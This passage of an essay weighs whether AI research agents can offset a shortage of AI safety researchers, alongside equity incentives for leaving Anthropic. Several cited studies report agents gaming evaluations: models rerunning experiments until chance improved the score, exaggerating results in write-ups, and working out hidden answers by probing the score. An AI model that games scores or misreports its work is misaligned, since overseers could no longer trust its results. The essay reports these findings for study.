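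Many people in AI safety no longer see Anthropic as an ally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it wants to show a careful company can succeed, so that others compete on safety too.

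Jobs at AI companies seem most valuable for work that changes how a model is trained, and least valuable for checking a company's claims about its own safety. An employee can find a problem that outsiders would miss, but the employer decides whether to publish it.

### Will the stock market listing free people to leave?

Unvested shares, which employees have been promised but will lose if they leave too soon, give them a financial reason to stay. Locked-up shares don't, because employees already own them and keep them if they resign, even though they can't sell them until a certain date.

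Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that leaving before shares vest can be costly. Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, giving up all of them. Coxon still has shares in OpenAI, a previous employer. According to Axios, other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably already received their stock.

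Selling shares can also make a lower salary easier to accept. The table compares three imaginary employees who could move to a nonprofit that pays $300,000. All three earn a salary of $400,000 at their company, and the first two would also receive $1 million in shares if they stayed another year. The last column divides each person's wealth after a year at the company by their wealth after a year at the nonprofit, ignoring tax and living costs.

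| Employee | Wealth now | Pay for another year at the company | Wealth if they stay ÷ wealth if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined recently | $100,000 | $1.4 million | 3.75 |
| Halfway through a grant of shares | $2 million | $1.4 million | 1.5 |
| Joined early, with all shares vested | $10 million | $400,000 | 1.01 |

Leaving barely affects the early employee's wealth, while the recent recruit would end the year with about a quarter of what they would have had by staying. A company can give early employees more reason to stay by granting them more shares. If the share price halved, the ratio of wealth after staying to wealth after leaving would fall from 3.75 to 2.5 for the recent recruit, but would hardly change for the person halfway through a grant. That person would lose less money by leaving, but would also have less wealth to fall back on.

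A large share of Anthropic's staff may be closer to the first row than the last. Fore reported more than 2,500 employees in August 2026, and Nolan reported more than 5,000 in November. If both figures were current when reported, about half the staff in November had joined too recently for any of their shares to have vested. The August figure may well have been out of date, but the company has clearly been growing fast.

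Early employees will be able to sell their shares in stages. After the first day's 315 million shares, MarketWatch lists releases of 303 million on both 15 December and 5 January, then 353 million on both 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow the company's annual results, with more after each later earnings report. Much of this stock belongs to investors and business partners. If money keeps people from leaving, departures should rise after these dates, mostly among those who joined early. Benton and Coxon both left before the listing, so for them at least, concern about AI mattered more than waiting for the money.

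Some people with enough money to leave AI companies will retire, start companies or donate instead of joining safety nonprofits. Others could fund their own safety research, since $10 million invested at a 4% return pays $400,000 a year. Unlike METR, they would not need a funder, but they might still struggle to find colleagues and get early access to the companies' models.

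## Can AI research agents make up for a shortage of people?

AI research agents, which design, run and interpret experiments with little human help, have beaten experienced safety researchers on some problems where a computer can score the result, and they cost far less per hour. A nonprofit that can't match an AI company's pay can still rent that company's models. Funders can therefore buy more research on such problems even if their money attracts few additional people. Agents do much worse at open-ended research, so they probably increase the need for senior researchers while reducing the need for junior ones. Agents also speed up capabilities research, perhaps more than they speed up safety research.

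### Substitutes and complements

Agents are substitutes for a group of researchers if cheaper agents reduce demand for them, and complements if cheaper agents increase it. The same agent can replace one researcher and make another more valuable, because research involves many different tasks. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in the work of a frontier AI company.

Suppose a safety project takes 80 hours of running experiments and 20 hours of judgement (choosing the question and checking the results). People cost $150 an hour, agents cost $22, and both need the same number of hours. The table shows what a budget of $1.5 million would buy.

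| Who does the work | Cost per project | Projects | Human hours on experiments | Human hours on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $15,000 | 100 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents run the experiments | $4,760 | 315 | 0 | 6,300 |
| Agents run the experiments, but need twice as much checking and direction | $7,760 | 193 | 0 | 7,700 |
| Agents do everything | $2,200 | 682 | 0 | 0 |

When agents run the experiments, people are no longer needed to run them, but demand for human judgement triples. Total human hours fall by 37%, though they would rise if the lower cost led funders to increase the budget by more than about 60%.

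But the field may not have 6,300 hours of judgement. If it has only 2,000, it can still complete just 100 projects, and much of the money saved on experiments will probably go to higher pay for the people who can judge them. If agents needed twice as much checking and direction, those 2,000 hours would cover only 50 projects, and the field would do better to keep employing people to run experiments. Agents would help more if they also freed the time that senior researchers spend supervising juniors.

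Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If agents ran the experiments a hundred times faster than people, the project in the example would take 20.8 hours instead of 100, which is less than five times faster.

### Problems with a clear score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23.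 The agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

At that price, $10 million would buy about as many hours as 230 people work in a year. But an hour of an agent's work is not always as useful as an hour of a person's. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten common faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Teams of five agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models and used the scores to improve the methods. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents took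 an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven faults the researchers tackled.

The contest was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate test, which is better evidence on the need for senior people, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents did much better when each began with a different broad research direction. Human guidance may add little on well-studied faults, where agents can find plenty of promising methods in the literature.

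*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of research taste that involves choosing experiments and interpreting the results. On eight machine learning tasks, the model under test decided what to try and what to conclude, while a second model wrote all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

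Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months.

These tasks also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from two other models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts'. More importantly for the supply of senior researchers, TasteVal gives models the problem, so it doesn't test whether they can choose problems worth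 months of work.

### New ideas and open questions

AI agents with a clear score to optimize still do poorly when the task calls for a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. The target was a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for training speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

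Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated how new and useful the methods were. Epoch AI's staff therefore had to check every result, and this extra work could cancel the savings in the example above. Newer models still failed to match the published method, even though they had probably seen it during training.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was a safety question from the UK AI Security Institute about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate computing budget. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the papers' original authors rejected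 both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed good hypotheses but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also spent less than half of the $3,000. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the sample was only two papers. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

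A good mentor might have caught some of these mistakes in a single meeting. For example, the agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. If an hour of a senior researcher's time can save a week of an agent's work, agents make that hour more valuable. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) supports this view. It studied agents that create tests for AI models and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas.

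Agents also can't yet fill METR's vacancies. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also have difficulty judging other people's plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that another researcher would agree with them 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

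Most of these studies used models that are several months old, and the newest are better. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from Epoch's work.

### What happens to junior jobs

Employers told MATS Research in late 2025 that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did. Experienced engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix. Juniors often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite the whole thing. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Frontier companies increasingly looked for exceptional research taste when hiring Iterators.

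Training programmes haven't shrunk so far. MATS has grown, and Anthropic has expanded its fellowship, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic fellows led the work on Chen and colleagues' agents and on *TASTE*. But funders may keep paying for training after employers have stopped hiring, so the number of junior vacancies would be a better test of the employers' prediction.

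If the prediction is right, the field could end up with too few senior researchers. An organisation that uses agents instead of hiring a junior researcher saves money, but the field loses someone who might have become a mentor. In the earlier model of mentors training mentors, halving the number of trainees cuts the growth rate of mentors from 14% a year to 7%.

Agents could also help people learn faster. If agents can run a month's experiments in two days, a newcomer can find out sooner whether a question was worth pursuing and try many more. Wen and colleagues suggest researchers could ask agents to explore a direction and report how well it works. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trained this way become better researchers.

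Faster training alone wouldn't make up for a large fall in junior hiring. With half as many trainees, halving the training time raises the growth rate only from 7% to 8%. Getting back to 14% would also require the share of trainees who become mentors to rise from 15% to about 24%. Agents might raise that share by giving trainees more practice at choosing projects, but juniors who accept an agent's work uncritically may learn less than those who do the work themselves. Funders who want more senior researchers in 2030 may therefore have to pay for junior posts even where an agent would do the immediate work more cheaply.

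### The same agents speed up capabilities research

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because, as the assessment discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

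In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful than Rohin Shah that agents will speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. Safety researchers can't release a dangerous system to see whether it causes harm, so they have to study weaker models or artificial situations and judge what the results imply. Agents are worst at this kind of judgement, which is also hard for people to check.

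Suppose agents do 80% of capabilities work and 50% of safety work a hundred times faster than people, and people do the rest at the old speed. Capabilities research then becomes 4.8 times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, so the ratio of safety to capabilities work falls by almost 60%. If agents could do 80% of both, the ratio wouldn't change. Safety organisations could raise the ratio by spending proportionally more on agents, but AI companies have much larger computing budgets and can use their newest models before anyone else.

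The ratio would also overstate safety's progress if agents' research were less reliable. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may share its errors, so a hundred agent-written studies could be much weaker evidence than a hundred by different people. Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about automation, but they also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. The hardest faults to fix may appear only when a model works for days at a time, which makes each proposed fix slow to test.

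Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without cheating. They found this difficult. Their agents worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, which none of the researchers had foreseen. Someone who can turn a vague safety concern into a reliable test could now put hundreds of agents to work on it, which makes people with the skills METR is looking for more valuable.
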